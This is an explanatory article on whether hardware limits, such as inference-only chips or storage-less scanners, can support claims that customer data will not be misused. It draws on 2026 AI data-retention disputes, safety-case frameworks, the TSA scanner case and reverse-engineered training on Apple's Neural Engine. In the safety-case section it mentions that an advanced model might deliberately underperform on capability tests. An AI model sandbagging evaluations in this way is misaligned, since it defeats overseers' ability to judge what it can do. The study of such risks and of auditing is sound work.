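# Hardware-level incapability as a basis for AI safety and data-misuse claims

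## What it means to say that hardware cannot misuse data

A hardware incapability claim is a claim that a specific part of a computer system cannot perform a specific computation because of how the hardware is built. A chip company may say that its processor runs AI models but cannot train them. A camera company may say that its sensor counts the people in a room but cannot send out their picture. Companies make such claims to reassure people about data misuse, which is the use of a person's or a customer's data beyond the agreed purpose, whether by training a model on it, keeping it, passing it on or analysing it for something else.

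A hardware limit is appealing because it is more durable than an ordinary privacy promise. A company can quickly rewrite its privacy policy, but it cannot add a circuit to a chip already installed in a customer's building. How much protection this gives depends on exactly what the hardware lacks. Some products sold with the word "cannot" do have the function, but something blocks it.

### The customer-data disputes of 2026

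On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, began storing business customers' prompts and the models' replies for 30 days whenever they used its most capable models. The change affected customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't store prompts or replies after it has answered. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and a filter that checks each prompt separately can miss the pattern. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them when an automated system flags something.

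Customers objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, and in mid-September The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported objections from more customers. According to the Reuters summary in NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears*, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable zero-retention guarantee. The chipmaker Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own models for internal work. Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor, barred its staff from using Anthropic's commercial model on proprietary cybersecurity work. These details come from unnamed people, and none of the companies immediately responded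 to Reuters.

The customers feared that models would learn from their intellectual property. Anthropic had already written on September 1, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never would. OpenAI likewise says that it does not train on business data by default. Both companies collect metadata about how customers use their services, and Tom's Hardware found it hard to learn what that metadata contains, as it reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. Anthropic has announced that it retains data, but nobody has publicly shown that it trained on the retained data.

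On September 8, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working on closely related questions and had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Buckmaster asked OpenAI staff whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. According to his account, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, they told him that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer when he asked again about training. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he was not accusing anyone.

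In its announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI denied that anyone had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It conceded that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely and noted that the proofs differ significantly. De-identification removes the details that identify a person, but it may leave the ideas in the data intact, as The Indian Express points out in *Navier-Stokes problem*. A day later OpenAI went further and told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

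That is a much firmer answer, but it covers only two months, while Buckmaster had spoken of drafts from the whole project. Outsiders also cannot check it. Andreas Thom, a mathematician in Dresden, had the same difficulty with an earlier OpenAI result. A researcher at the company told him "that did not happen", and Thom replied that this left open whether his conversations had entered the training data. Whether a system was trained on somebody's files is a separate question from whether it recently looked them up. The training question is far harder to settle afterwards, and OpenAI itself could not settle it for at least a day.

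### From "we will not" to "we cannot"

OpenAI's page on business privacy gives the older style of assurance, "We do not train our models on your data by default." The words "by default" matter because defaults differ between products and change over time. Personal account users have to opt out of training, as Mills (2026) noted in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Anthropic did not train on consumer chats until August 2025, when it announced that it would do so unless users opted out, according to Business Today's *Anthropic to use Claude conversations for AI training unless users opt out* (2025). That change did not apply to business customers. When Anthropic temporarily returned eligible customers to zero retention in 2026, it reserved the right to modify or withdraw the arrangement, according to its *Covered Models*. Palantir's demand for an irrevocable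 guarantee makes sense given that such terms can change.

OpenAI uses the newer style in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026). Where OpenAI stores a customer's content for safety checks, the customer holds the encryption keys and OpenAI staff have no copy of them, so "they cannot access the underlying content". In September, the Canadian company Cohere announced that even it could not see what customers send to one of its services, which runs models inside a hardware-isolated area of the processor. Jones (2025), in *Startups bet on encrypted AI to win over privacy-wary users*, reported that the startup NEAR AI was already selling something similar in 2025. According to Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, the Anthropic and OpenAI disputes are both about whether a vendor's promise not to look is enough, or whether a customer needs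 proof that the vendor structurally cannot. *Privacy in an AI World Should be the Default Not a Feature*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, fully supports requiring proof. It argues that a promise becomes negotiable once a government, an investor or a buyer of the company pushes hard enough, so customers should ask vendors "can you expose our data?" and accept only the answer that the system's structure makes this impossible.

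Some security professionals disagree. In Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*, John Strand, who owns a security firm, says that logging is a basic part of security and that the outcry resembles the early fuss over cloud computing. Donald McFarlane, a board member at another firm, would rather put legal duties on whoever holds the data, modeled on bailment, the body of law about looking after other people's goods. Both have a point, because a customer with no logs has trouble finding out who stole its password. But for data too sensitive even for a 30-day log, Strand recommends running an openly available model on machines the customer controls, which also ensures that the AI company cannot see the data.

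The newer claims that data "cannot" be misused also have qualifications. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for human review, even for customers with zero retention, because US law requires it to report them. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* acknowledges that some of the guarantees depend on Intel and Nvidia having built their hardware correctly.

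The idea of backing such claims with hardware predates these disputes. In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, argued that AI developers should make claims about their systems that outsiders can check, and proposed hardware as one way to support those claims. Its recommendations included work on the security features of AI chips, which at the time were less advanced than those of ordinary processors.

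### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of stored numbers, its *weights*, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Everything the model has learned is in the weights. *Inference* is running the model to get an output. If x is the input and w the weights, inference computes the output y = f(x; w) and does not change w.

*Training* changes w. In the usual method, the computer runs the model on an example, measures how wrong the output is (the loss, L), and works backwards through the calculation to find how L would respond to a small change in each weight. That collection of responses is the gradient, ∇L. The computer then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

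w ← w − η∇L(w)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training repeats this a great many times. Compared with inference it needs an additional backward calculation, room for the intermediate results, and permission to overwrite the weights.

A language model also needs working memory. It produces text in small pieces called tokens, and for each new token it uses a processed form of everything earlier in the conversation. The *KV cache* stores that processed form so the computer doesn't have to rebuild it each time. (The letters stand for "keys" and "values", the two sets of numbers stored for each token; these keys are unrelated to encryption.) In Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, the cache takes about 330 kilobytes per token at the usual precision, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes over three gigabytes. Even a server that keeps no records has to hold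 a large amount of data derived from the customer's text while it answers.

An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. LoRA, the common low-rank kind, adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a large table of weights W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is eight columns wide and A is eight rows high, the adapter for that table holds about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. Somebody can therefore train a model on one company's documents while keeping nearly all of its numbers fixed.

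### Four kinds of misuse and what each one needs

To train on a customer's data, a machine needs the data in readable form, a processor that can compute weight updates, and writable memory that retains the new weights or adapter. A machine that lacks any of these cannot train on the data, but a copy of the data can still be used for training on another machine.

Keeping data takes very little computation, but it requires storage that outlasts the request. The dispute with Anthropic was essentially about data retention. A company that has the storage may also be ordered to use it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI was contesting a court order to store all consumer ChatGPT conversations indefinitely, including ones users had deleted. A company whose machine had nowhere to store the data could not comply with such an order unless the machine was rebuilt.

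A machine needs a channel to pass data on, such as a network cable, a radio, a removable drive, or a screen that someone can photograph with a phone. The channel can be slow. Ten thousand words of plain English are about 60 kilobytes, which a link carrying a thousand bits per second can send in about eight minutes.

Analysis for another purpose is the difficult case because it needs only inference, which the customer is already paying for. A chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is told to summarise a contract for the client or to search it for the client's weak points. The safety system that Anthropic began releasing in November shows how similar permitted analysis and misuse can be. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) describes how customers store their own logs and hold the keys, while software run by the cloud provider scans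 the logs for signs of attack. Customers agreed to that scan, so it is not misuse, but a scan for trade secrets would use the same circuits. The safeguards against such a scan are the software's instructions and the limit on its output, since Anthropic receives an alert but not the data behind it.

### Five strengths of incapability

"Cannot" is strongest where the function is *absent*, meaning that the circuit or connection does not exist. Closing the lid of a recent Mac laptop disconnects the microphone in hardware, and according to Apple's security documentation, no software can reconnect it, even with the highest operating-system privileges. This applies only while the lid is shut and only to that microphone, so a phone on the same table can still pick up sound.

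A *disabled* function has a circuit, but the maker has permanently cut it off, typically by blowing a microscopic fuse on the chip. Intel's Alder Lake desktop processors of 2021 contained circuits for AVX-512, a set of wide arithmetic instructions that Intel did not support on those chips. Some owners found they could turn the instructions on through the motherboard's settings, and in 2022 Intel said it would fuse them off in later production. Two processors of the same model can therefore have different capabilities, and nothing on the box distinguishes them.

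A *gated* function is one that the circuit can perform but that firmware (the built-in software that controls a device), a key or a licence blocks. Early in 2021 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 3060, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted the cards to go to gamers, and it said that a secure handshake between the driver software, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit. Within weeks Nvidia released a test driver that accidentally included code to remove it. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards Nvidia had sold by then. This was possible because the circuits could always mine at full speed. OpenAI's customer-held keys are also a gate, but the customer, not the manufacturer, controls it, which is an improvement for the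 customer.

An *unexposed* function is one that the hardware can perform but the official software does not offer, such as training on the Neural Engine in Apple's chips. Nothing blocks it, so anyone who works out how to address the hardware directly can use it. The manufacturer may never have meant the omission as a security measure.

The weakest case is the *impractical* function, which the hardware can perform, but only at a speed or cost that people think prohibitive, such as training a large model on a laptop. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. A model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of text therefore needs 8.4 × 10²² operations, which would take a laptop that performs a trillion a second about 2,700 years. However, training only an adapter for the same model on a million tokens of a company's internal reports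 would take far less time. Because the original weights stay fixed, this takes roughly four operations per weight per token, or 2.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, and if the model fits in memory, the same laptop could process the reports once in about eight hours.

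## The argument from "this part cannot" to "the data is safe"

A hardware limit is a fact about one component, but a customer wants to know what will happen to the data. Connecting the two takes an argument. Other industries have a standard form for this called a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) note that six UK industries use them and describe how AI developers could write them too.

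*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objectives state what counts as safe enough, the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope gives the conditions under which the case holds. The case has to be about outcomes, so an objective would be something like "nobody will train a model on these patients' recordings". "This chip contains no training circuit" describes a product, and can serve as evidence for that objective. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

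Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that good safety cases are so hard to write and review that a bad one can give false assurance. Hardware claims seem especially prone to this, because the statement about the chip may be true and well documented, and a reviewer may be satisfied before reaching the rest of the argument.

### Failed tests and missing circuits

Clymer and colleagues sort arguments for AI safety into four groups and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant who can't walk yet (inability), is in jail (control), or wouldn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security service vouches that it is safe (deference). An inability argument claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed.

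For an AI model, the argument starts with a red team, a group that plays the attacker and lists ways somebody could use the model to cause harm. The team designs safe stand-in tasks that the model would have to manage before it could cause those harms. The developer then trains the model on those tasks and finds that it still fails. The argument also requires that the training is good enough to bring out the ability if the model has it, that the red team is roughly as inventive as real attackers, and that the model stays incapable even if it learns or somebody modifies it during use.

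A failed test is weak evidence of inability. A developer can show that a model has an ability by getting it to perform the task once, but a failure may only mean that the prompt was poor, and a more advanced model might deliberately underperform. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask for a margin of safety, meaning that the model fails even at much easier versions of the task.

Evidence from a chip's design avoids some of these problems. The circuits are drawn before the chip is made, so an inspector can look for the function directly. If a sensor has no connection to the outside world, no input will make it transmit. Inspection helps less when the function shares hardware with other functions. A radio is a distinct piece of hardware, but training consists largely of the same multiplications and additions as inference, so a missing "training" block is much weaker evidence than a missing antenna.

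*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and proposes a classification of the claims that safety cases make. It calls a claim capability-limited when safety depends on what the system cannot do. Such a claim is *intrinsic* if the inability lies in the model itself, and *control-based* if it comes from design choices around the model, such as leaving out a network connection. For both kinds, the paper asks for more than test scores: either inspection of the mechanism or adversarial validation, which is a serious attempt to get past the limit.

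Lee and colleagues allow deductive reasoning for control-based claims, for example that an AI system with no external network access cannot exfiltrate sensitive data. They warn that deduction needs stable premises, and that a formal proof is useful only if the design in the proof matches the system as built. Their example is missing the premise that data cannot leave the system any other way, such as on a removable drive.

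A chip that cannot train models works more like a control on data misuse than proof that nobody can misuse the data. If the data gets out, someone can train on it with another machine. Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a condition of every control argument, which makes sense because a thief could run a stolen model without the controls. A hardware claim about data safety likewise requires that the data be secure.

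### Six premises

The full argument has six premises. In them, F is a computation, such as calculating new weights, and C is the part that supposedly cannot do it.

1. The misuse needs computation F.
2. Part C cannot do F.
3. The data reaches only C, or only parts that also cannot do F.
4. C's outputs do not carry the data elsewhere.
5. The installed part is the part that somebody examined.
6. None of this changes later.

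A statement like "our chip cannot train" covers premise 2 and leaves the other five to the customer.

Without premise 1, the hardware limit may be real but fail to prevent the harm at issue. A missing training circuit does not stop anyone from retaining the data or searching it for trade secrets. A vendor can also define F too narrowly. If F is the backward calculation in the usual training method, zeroth-order training is still possible because it estimates the weight changes from forward runs alone.

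The five strengths of incapability matter for premise 2. If the function is merely gated, the premise means that C cannot do F until somebody with the key decides otherwise. The argument then depends on the keyholder's intentions, so the customer again has to judge whether to trust a promise.

Premise 3 concerns the parts around C. An AI chip rarely receives data directly from the outside world. An ordinary processor usually collects and prepares the data first, and ordinary processors can train, though slowly. Even requiring "parts that also cannot do F" is not enough, because two parts may do together what neither can do alone. For example, a chip that can compute new weights but cannot store them might sit beside memory that can. Clymer and colleagues address this by dividing a system into subsystems and checking what each could do alone, then what they could do in combination. Premise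 3 also needs the check on combinations.

Premise 4 is strictly part of premise 3, since data contained in an output goes wherever the output goes. It is listed separately because someone tracing data into a chip may stop there and overlook the output.

A product built to output text cannot satisfy the premise that its hardware is unable to disclose the data it processes, since a summary of a letter, for example, contains much of the letter. A sensor that emits one number a minute can satisfy it.

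Premise 5 is that the installed chip matches the one that was examined. The owner of one of Intel's Alder Lake processors, for example, could have learned very little from an examination of another. Checking for a match requires separate methods.

Premise 6 fails when a technician swaps a board, a firmware update opens a gate, or the owner plugs in a network card. Lee and colleagues point out that AI products often depend on models that another company can update outside the operator's control, so the operator cannot freeze the configuration that an assessor approved. Clymer and colleagues tie each safety case to a fixed period of use and would require a new assessment to extend that period. A circuit is harder to change than software, but this helps only with C, not the rest of the machine.

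The premises also differ in how much work they still need. Clymer and colleagues mention the option of giving each claim a probability and combining the probabilities. If an auditor is 95 per cent confident of each of the six premises and the doubts are independent, the auditor's confidence that all six hold is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. Complete certainty about the chip would raise this only to 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, so the vendor would gain more by working on the other five premises.

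### A transcription box in a clinic

Suppose a clinic buys a device that turns consultations into written notes. The speech model runs on a chip that, in this example, lacks a training function in the strictest sense. The vendor writes in its leaflet, "This device cannot train AI on your patients' words."

Inside the box, a microphone feeds an ordinary processor, which cleans up the sound and sends it to the chip. The chip returns text, which the processor sends to the clinic's records system and writes to a log so that the vendor's engineers can investigate mistakes. Every night the box sends the log to the vendor's support server, which is an ordinary machine with graphics processors.

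If five doctors each spend 200 minutes a day in consultations, and people speak about 150 words a minute, the box transcribes 150,000 words a day. Over 250 working days that makes 37.5 million words, or about 50 million tokens. As plain text this takes up roughly 225 megabytes, which fits on a USB stick. At four operations per weight per token, training an adapter for a model with 7 billion weights takes 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations for one pass through the text. A server performing 100 trillion operations a second would finish that pass in about four hours.

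The lack of a training circuit in the clinic's device does not slow the vendor's training on patients' words elsewhere. The leaflet is still literally true, because the device did not do the training. If the chip accepts new weights, the vendor could load the trained model into next year's devices, which would then run a model trained on the clinic's patients' words.

Premises 1 and 2 hold here, but premises 3 and 4 fail. Switching off the log would stop the copying, but that is a setting the vendor could reverse. To base the argument on hardware, the designer would have to remove the box's connection to the vendor and any storage that survives a loss of power, and leave only one physical link, to the clinic's records system. The ordinary processor could still train a small adapter in principle, but would lose it when the power went off. The designer would also have to prevent the adapter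 from leaving over the remaining link. Someone independent would then need to check that the installed box matches this design, and recheck it after every repair.

With those additions, it follows that the vendor cannot use the box to obtain the consultations and train on them elsewhere. But no change to the box could justify the broader reading of the leaflet, that nobody can train on the patients' words. The notes have to leave the box because they are what the clinic paid for, and they go to a records server that can copy them or train on them. Once the notes are there, the patients depend on access controls, the clinic's contract with its software supplier, and medical privacy law.

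### Airport body scanners

In February 2007 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, began testing scanners that produce detailed images of the body under the clothes. It assured travellers that the technology had "zero storage capability" and that the officer viewing an image could not print, export, store or transmit it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research organisation in Washington, quoted these assurances in its *Freedom of Information Act Request and Request for Expedited Processing* (2009) and asked for the technical documents behind them. EPIC sued in November 2009 and received the first documents in December.

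One of them, TSA's *Operational Requirements Document Whole Body Imager Aviation Applications* (2006), predates the assurances. It prohibited scanners in the field from recording images, but required that one scanner, chosen by the government, be able to record them for training. A "superuser" with a password managed by TSA would control the function, which would be "disabled on operational systems". The document also required an Ethernet connector and compatibility with wireless networks.

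TSA's later purchasing rules, *Procurement Specification for Whole Body Imager Devices for Checkpoint Operations* (2008), described two modes. In screening mode, the scanner had to block the export of passengers' images, but in test mode it could export raw images in real time. Users with the highest access level, Level Z, could enter test mode, turn off the privacy filters and reach the operating system. The specification also called for USB, Ethernet and a high-capacity internal drive. In *Preliminary Analysis*, a review of the specification for EPIC, Rotenberg, Verdi and McCall (2010) argued that such drives would be unnecessary unless the scanners stored images. This argument is slightly overstated, since the scanners also kept records of events such as logins, but the test mode supports their main point without it.

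Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House Committee on Homeland Security, asked TSA to explain. TSA (2010) confirmed that the scanners had "the ability to store and transmit data" and said that only three testing and training sites had these functions enabled. Airport staff could not enable them. The reply listed 45 Level Z users, including 26 vendor technicians. Asked when anyone could put a scanner into test mode at an airport, TSA answered that there were no circumstances in which this "would" happen. EPIC's *TSA Concedes Body Scanners Store and Record Images* (2010) highlighted the word "would" because TSA had not disputed that it could happen.

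Parts of the reply are hard to reconcile. TSA quoted its specification as prohibiting local storage of images "in all modes", but acknowledged recording images at its test sites. It also wrote that airport scanners could not transmit images, then a few lines later that the images travelled in encrypted form to a remote viewing room. The 2006 requirements specified remote viewing from at least 100 feet away, so every scanner had to send images to a viewing room, and "cannot transmit" can only have meant that the scanners could not send them anywhere else.

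EPIC (2010) later learned that the government held about 2,000 scanner photos. These were test images, so they confirm that the machines could store pictures but are not evidence that TSA kept pictures of travellers. TSA had been more careful before the dispute. In its January 2008 privacy assessment, it acknowledged that the equipment could collect and store an image, and said that the manufacturer would disable storage before a scanner went to an airport.

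TSA called the function "disabled," but of the five strengths, "gated" is the accurate one. The specification gave Level Z users a way into test mode, and TSA's explanation to Congress relied on factory settings and user privileges, with no mention of a blown fuse or a missing drive. Premise 2 was therefore false in its strong form, and the assurance depended on what 45 people would do. Under the 2006 document, only one scanner needed to record, so TSA could have ordered that one with extra hardware and the rest without it. This would probably have been more expensive and made tests less informative, because the scanner being tested would have differed from the ordinary ones.

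Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators commission, alongside every safety case, a "risk case" in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. EPIC's memo served roughly the same purpose for the scanners, but EPIC had to sue to get the documents.

### Changes of policy and ownership

The scanner dispute also provides the best argument for hardware limits. In October 2007 TSA described the scan as a voluntary alternative to a pat-down for passengers already selected for extra screening. In February 2009 it announced that passengers at six airports would have to go through the scanner instead of the metal detector, and in April it planned to extend this to all airports, as EPIC recounted in its request. TSA reversed a public assurance within a year and a half without having to alter any machines.

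If the scanners had lacked the hardware to store images, TSA could have changed its storage policy just as fast, but the new policy would have had no effect until someone refitted every scanner. The same is true when a company is up for sale, gets new management or receives a court order. A refit costs money and is hard to hide from the people who work next to the machine.

This argument works for absent and disabled functions but not for gated ones, because a new owner acquires the keys along with the company. A new owner can also stop supporting the old machines and sell customers a replacement without the limit, so the protection lasts only as long as the installed hardware. Data that the hardware handled but never kept remains protected even after that. If somebody bought the transcription company after a year, they would acquire 225 megabytes of the clinic's consultations under the original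 design and none under the design without a log or a connection.

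## Inference chips and the claim that they cannot train

An inference accelerator is a chip designed or sold for running models rather than training them. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers its Inferentia chips for deploying models and its Trainium chips for training them. A company that handles customer data only on inference chips may want to tell customers that its hardware cannot train models. The claim is true only if training needs something the chip lacks, but most of what training needs is arithmetic that inference already uses.

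### The arithmetic of training

Most of the computation in a neural network happens in linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W and outputs y = Wx. To train the layer, the computer also needs to know how the loss would respond to a small change in each output. That list of responses is the error signal, d. The chain rule of calculus then gives two results:

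gradient for the weights = d xᵀ

error signal for the layer before = Wᵀ d

The raised T means that rows and columns are swapped. The first result is a table with one entry per weight. The weight in row i and column j affects the loss only by multiplying input j and adding the product to output i, so its entry is output i's error signal times input j. The second result is each input's total effect on the loss, summed over all the outputs, and the previous layer uses it as its own d.

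Both gradients are matrix products, like y = Wx. *AGZO* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training with little memory, gives the weight gradient for many tokens at once as QHᵀ, where the columns of H are the tokens' inputs and the columns of Q are their error signals. Each of the three products takes one multiplication and one addition per weight per token, which gives the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight per token. Training an adapter takes about four because the computer can skip d xᵀ for the fixed weights.

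A chip designed to multiply data only by stored weights could compute Wx for inference but could not directly compute d xᵀ, the weight gradient used in training, because that product multiplies data by data. However, a chip that runs language models also needs data-by-data products, because these models compare the tokens in a conversation by multiplying processed forms of them together.

For example, a layer with one output and two weights, both equal to 1, turns the input (1, 2) into 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4 and the error signal is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. The gradient is −4 times the input, or (−4, −8). With a step size of 0.05, the weights move to (1.2, 1.4), the output rises to 4, and the loss falls to 1.

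### What a chip would have to lack

A chip cannot train a model if the model's weights cannot be changed. A few chips have the model built into their circuits, but other accelerators load the weights from memory because their buyers want to run more than one model and replace old models with new ones.

The backward pass also needs intermediate values from the forward pass. The product d xᵀ uses the layer's input, so the computer has to either keep each layer's input until the backward pass reaches that layer or recalculate it then. A chip with little memory can store the inputs in the host machine's memory. Recalculating them takes longer but doesn't prevent training. To block both methods, the chip would have to keep its intermediate values from ever leaving and also be unable to run a single layer as a separate job.

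The third requirement is precision. Many AI chips calculate with 16-bit numbers, which in the usual format cannot exceed 65,504 and round very small values to zero. Error signals are often very small, so programmers multiply the loss by a large constant before the backward pass and divide it out afterwards. Rounding can also erase weight updates, since adding 0.0001 to a 16-bit weight of 1 leaves it at 1. To avoid this, an ordinary processor next to the chip can keep a more precise copy of the weights and send the chip a rounded version.

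Amazon's inference chips do not seem to lack any of the three. SemiAnalysis, which covers the chip industry, describes Inferentia2 and Trainium1 as nearly the same chip, except that Inferentia2 has two ports for connecting to other chips and Trainium1 has four. Having fewer ports makes it harder for many chips to share one large training run, but it doesn't limit the arithmetic each chip can do. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a 2023 blog post showed Inferentia being repurposed for training. Training is therefore at most an unexposed function on these chips, and a customer would be wrong to infer from the product category "inference chip" that they cannot train.

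### Training on Apple's Neural Engine

The best-documented case is Apple's Neural Engine, a block of circuits for running AI models that has been in iPhone chips since 2017 and Mac chips since 2020. The only official way to use it is through Core ML, Apple's software for running models inside apps. Core ML assigns each part of a model to the engine, the graphics processor or the main processor (CPU), without reporting the assignment to the developer. *Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026), a manual based on reverse engineering, reports that when Apple's own software fine-tunes a model on a device, the forward pass may use the engine but the backward pass runs elsewhere.

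In early 2026 a developer known as maderix worked out how to access Apple's Neural Engine without Core ML and used it to train language models. The project, *ANE Training*, began as a weekend experiment and was written with help from Anthropic's Claude. On a Mac with an M4 chip, one training step took 91 milliseconds for a model with 109 million weights and 412 milliseconds for one with 596 million. According to the project's description, the old limit was due to software and never to "hardware capability".

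The project split training between the engine and the CPU, although the same description opens by calling it "pure ANE compute". The engine ran most of the forward pass and calculated the error signals, Wᵀd. The CPU calculated the loss and the weight gradients, d xᵀ, and updated the weights. It also handled some smaller parts of the forward pass, partly because the engine does not apply the mask that stops a language model from using later tokens. Very small error signals rounded to zero in the engine's 16-bit arithmetic, so the program multiplied the loss by 256 times the number of layers.

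*Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026) built on this work and trained a model with 110 million weights for 1,000 steps in 22 minutes on an M4 Max. Apple's compiler writes a model's weights into the compiled program, but they can still be changed, so this is not the read-only restriction that an inference-only claim needs. Kumaresan's first version recompiled the programs at every step, which took 4.2 of the 5.1 seconds per step. The second version unloaded the 60 programs that contained weights, overwrote their weight files on disk and reloaded them, which took half a second. maderix passed the weights to the engine as input data, so the program never had to change.

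The model Kumaresan trained was not useful. Over 1,000 steps, its loss fell from 12.3 to either 8.9 or 9.6, as the paper gives both figures. Guessing evenly among all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of about 10.4, so the trained model was slightly better than guessing. Kumaresan presents the run as evidence that the training loop is mechanically stable, which was an achievement because an earlier attempt by others had broken down at the second step.

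Neither project showed whether the engine could do all of the training, because the CPU computed the weight gradients, d xᵀ, in both. Bryngelson settled the question by moving those gradients and the weight updates onto the engine. A search of Apple's compiler had found no backward operations for the engine, only gradient operations for the graphics processor. Bryngelson therefore wrote the backward pass as a second set of forward operations, mainly matrix products, and the weight update as a third. The weights stayed in the engine's working memory between steps. For the operations tested, the direction of the gradients matched that of the exact gradients to four decimal places.

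A small network trained this way to read handwritten digits got 90.8 per cent of test images right on an M1 chip after 300 steps and 90.7 per cent on an M5. Bryngelson also reports that transformers, the type of network behind language models, train from start to finish on the engine.

| | *ANE Training* | Kumaresan | Bryngelson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | M4 | M4 Max | M1 and M5 |
| Model | Language models, 109 and 596 million weights | Language model, 110 million weights | Small image network |
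| Forward pass | Mostly engine | Mostly engine | Engine |
| Error signals (Wᵀd) | Engine | Engine, except the final layer | Engine |
| Weight gradients (d xᵀ) | CPU | CPU | Engine |
| Weight update | CPU | CPU | Engine |
| Time per step | 91 and 412 ms | 1,345 ms | No faster than the CPU or graphics processor |

A chip may be able to train even if none of its operations is labeled as training, because a backward pass can be built from other operations. An auditor who asked for the engine's list of operations in 2025 would have received an accurate list with no training operation on it, and might have wrongly signed off the claim that the engine cannot train. An auditor has to ask whether the chip's operations can be combined into the forbidden computation, which is a much harder question.

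Training on the engine is slow. *ANE Training* used only 5 to 9 per cent of the chip's peak speed, and its author warns that it doesn't replace graphics processors for anything beyond small research models. But misusing a customer's data may take only a small training job. Kumaresan's program ran at 0.66 trillion operations a second. At that speed, training an adapter for the 596-million-weight model with one pass over a million tokens of a company's reports would take about an hour. Anyone relying on slowness to prevent misuse would have to show that an attacker needs far more training than that.

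None of this changes what a dishonest app could do on a Mac, since the CPU and graphics processor can already train models. The case matters as evidence about other inference chips. Kumaresan suggests probing Qualcomm, Samsung and Google chips in the same way but has tested only the M4 Max, and some of those chips may have stricter limits. Apple could also block the unofficial route in a software update, which would make training on the engine a gated function rather than an unexposed one.

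### Training with forward runs alone

Zeroth-order training does without the backward pass. The computer picks a random direction z, with one number for each weight. It runs the model with the weights shifted slightly along z, runs it again with the weights shifted the opposite way, and compares the two losses:

g = [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / 2ε

w ← w − ηgz

Here ε is the size of the shift and η is the size of the step. g is a single number, the slope of the loss in the direction z. If the loss rises along z, the weights move in the opposite direction.

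The two-weight layer from before has weights (1, 1), input (1, 2), right answer 5 and loss 4. Suppose z is (1, −1) and ε is 0.1. With weights (1.1, 0.9), the layer outputs 2.9 and the loss is 4.41. With weights (0.9, 1.1), it outputs 3.1 and the loss is 3.61. So g = (4.41 − 3.61) / 0.2 = 4. With the same step size of 0.05, the weights move to (0.8, 1.2) and the loss falls to 3.24, compared with 1 after one step of the ordinary method.

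The next random direction might be (1, 1). The two losses are then 2.25 and 4.41, g is −10.8, and the weights move to (1.34, 1.74), where the loss is about 0.03. That direction is a lucky draw, but luck matters far less with two weights than with billions, where nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the one that would help most. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Lin and colleagues calculate that, for a table with D weights, the expected similarity between a zeroth-order step and the true gradient is about √(2/πD). For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that is 0.0002.

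It was therefore surprising when Sadhika Malladi and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method worked well on language models. Their version, MeZO, stores the seed of the random-number generator instead of the direction z and regenerates z when needed. Training therefore takes about as much memory as inference, and roughly a quarter of what ordinary fine-tuning takes. One likely reason it works is that the model has already learned the language before fine-tuning starts, and adapting it to a new task requires changes in relatively few directions.

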